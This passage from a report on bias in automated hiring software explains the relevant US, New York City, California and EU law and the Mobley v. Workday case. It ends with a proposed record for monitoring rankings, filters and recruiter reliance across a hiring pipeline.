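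An employer also needs permission to run altered CVs through the live product. This test requires only the output ranks, not access to the model. It can show that a care break lowers C by 30 places, but the examiner still needs the vendor's help to identify which component is responsible.

### Disparate impact in the United States

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a hiring practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. The applicant has to show disparate impact, meaning the practice disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that excludes fewer people. An impact ratio below 0.8 can support such a claim but does not settle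 it.

The disparate-impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. The rule excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that a diploma was related to doing the work. An applicant could challenge a matcher that marks people down for having no degree on the same grounds, but would have to show the effect on a protected group.

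Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from such cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on adverse impact from hiring algorithms has also disappeared. The order can't repeal a statute, though, and private applicants can still sue. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI.

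### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools no more than a year before use. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer publishes a summary and notifies candidates, but the tool does not have to reach any particular ratio. The audit does not cover age, disability, education or career history. The auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a gap at one of them.

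Compliance appears weak. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and others in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Employers with poor results also have an obvious reason not to publish them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

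California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to hiring software. They cover proxies, which they define as characteristics closely correlated with a protected trait. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations do not require a bias test, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that finds a problem with how its system treats C's career break and ignores it could be in a worse position than one that fixes it.

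### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias and monitor it after sale. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates it is being used. Public bodies such as Barcelona Activa will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Galdón-Clavell reports that the EU agreed in May to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

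The Act requires providers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that awareness won't be enough, since participants who thought poorly of the recommendations still followed them.

Other EU law already applies. Equality directives ban indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. They set no numerical threshold like 0.8. Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning may well apply to a ranking that recruiters nearly always follow.

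### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case, against Workday, is far from a verdict, and no court has found that the company's software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias, and Workday disputes this, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

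The rulings so far concern which claims can go forward. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use it, but not as an employment agency (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval to a collective action for applicants over 40 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026).

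An order of June 22, 2026 matters most for people with unusual careers. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of poor health. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin allowed this claim to proceed, along with claims under California law. A podcast by their law firm, Duane Morris, notes that the allegations include employment gaps, but that Workday had not argued that the allegations were insufficient. It had argued only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add them. The order therefore doesn't establish that marking a candidate down for a career gap is disability discrimination.

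In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer decides whether to turn on features such as Candidate Skills Match, a challenged feature that compares a CV with a job posting. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

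These are one side's arguments, but they show which records an auditor or a court needs. A log of which feature scored which application would settle the first point, and applicants' ages, stored separately from the matching data, would let someone test for the effect itself.

### The legal gap for non-traditional candidates

Discrimination law mostly protects non-traditional candidates only when their career path correlates with a protected trait, and the evidence has to show the effect on the group with that trait. For example, a filter that removes people who took career breaks for caregiving may disadvantage women. The filter does just as much harm to a man who took such a break, but a claim of disparate impact on women would not fit his case.

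B is a partial exception in the United States. Federal law bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of military service. But the service must be a motivating factor, and a matcher that links "battalion stores" to retail has no motive, so this law may offer little help. California also protects veteran or military status and allows disparate-impact claims, which suit B's problem better. EU equality directives do not list military service as a protected ground.

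A 30-year-old career changer with no degree, whose career path doesn't correlate with any protected trait, may have no legal claim in any jurisdiction, even if the software ranks them far lower than their ability warrants. Their only protection is often the employer's interest in finding good staff. A system can therefore meet every legal test and still fail the checks on labels, skill links and altered CVs.

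### Limits on reranking by group

In the United States, reranking candidates by race or sex to guarantee places to an affected group is legally risky, even if the aim is to correct a bias. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is unsettled whether a matcher's score counts as such a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can't throw out test results because of their racial pattern unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

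EU law is somewhat more permissive. The Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer an equally qualified candidate of the under-represented sex, as long as they consider each candidate individually. It has rejected automatic preference, and a reranker that moves people up by a fixed formula looks closer to that.

Minimum shares for people without degrees or with career gaps raise fewer legal problems, because neither is a protected trait. They can still affect protected groups, as when a guaranteed share for former soldiers mostly benefits men. Removing an unnecessary degree filter or adding a missing synonym is safer, since it changes the process for everyone and needs no group labels.

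### A monitoring record

Monitoring has to track candidates through the whole process, because any stage can change after an audit. A recruiter may start using a new filter, or the vendor may update the model without telling anyone. The following record would have filled most of the gaps in Barcelona.

| What to log | What to check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, search terms and filters for each vacancy | How many people each filter removes, by group | Monthly |
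| CV phrases and the skills the software linked them to | Share of missing and wrong links in a sample, by group | Quarterly |
| Every applicant's score, rank and last stage reached, with the model and ontology versions | Impact ratio at each stage, within each type of job | Quarterly |
| Results for a fixed set of altered CVs | Shortlist places lost because of one feature | Quarterly and before every update |
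| Which CVs recruiters opened, contacted or moved, and why | How far choices follow the ranking | Quarterly |
| Interviews, hires and later performance | How well low-ranked people did when they got a chance | Yearly |

The employer should tag each kind of non-traditional candidate separately, because in a single combined group a rise in C's chances could hide a fall in B's. Where the law allows, the employer should collect sex, age, ethnicity and disability through voluntary answers and keep them from both recruiters and the matcher. Combinations such as women with care breaks are worth checking when they include enough people. The record should also show how many people gave no answer, since 24% of Barcelona's entries had no gender recorded.

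A review should start immediately when a new filter is added, when an update makes altered CVs lose more shortlist places than CVs with a harmless edit, or when a required field blocks profiles from one group. An impact ratio below 0.8 is also a reasonable trigger if it is statistically significant, though small groups may need several quarters of data to reach significance.

Repeated checks produce some false alarms, so the employer should use a stricter standard of statistical significance for the automatic trigger. The employer should also have someone read the CVs behind any ratio that stays below 0.8 for two quarters, even if the result is not statistically significant. That person needs the authority to switch off a filter or hold back an update during the review.
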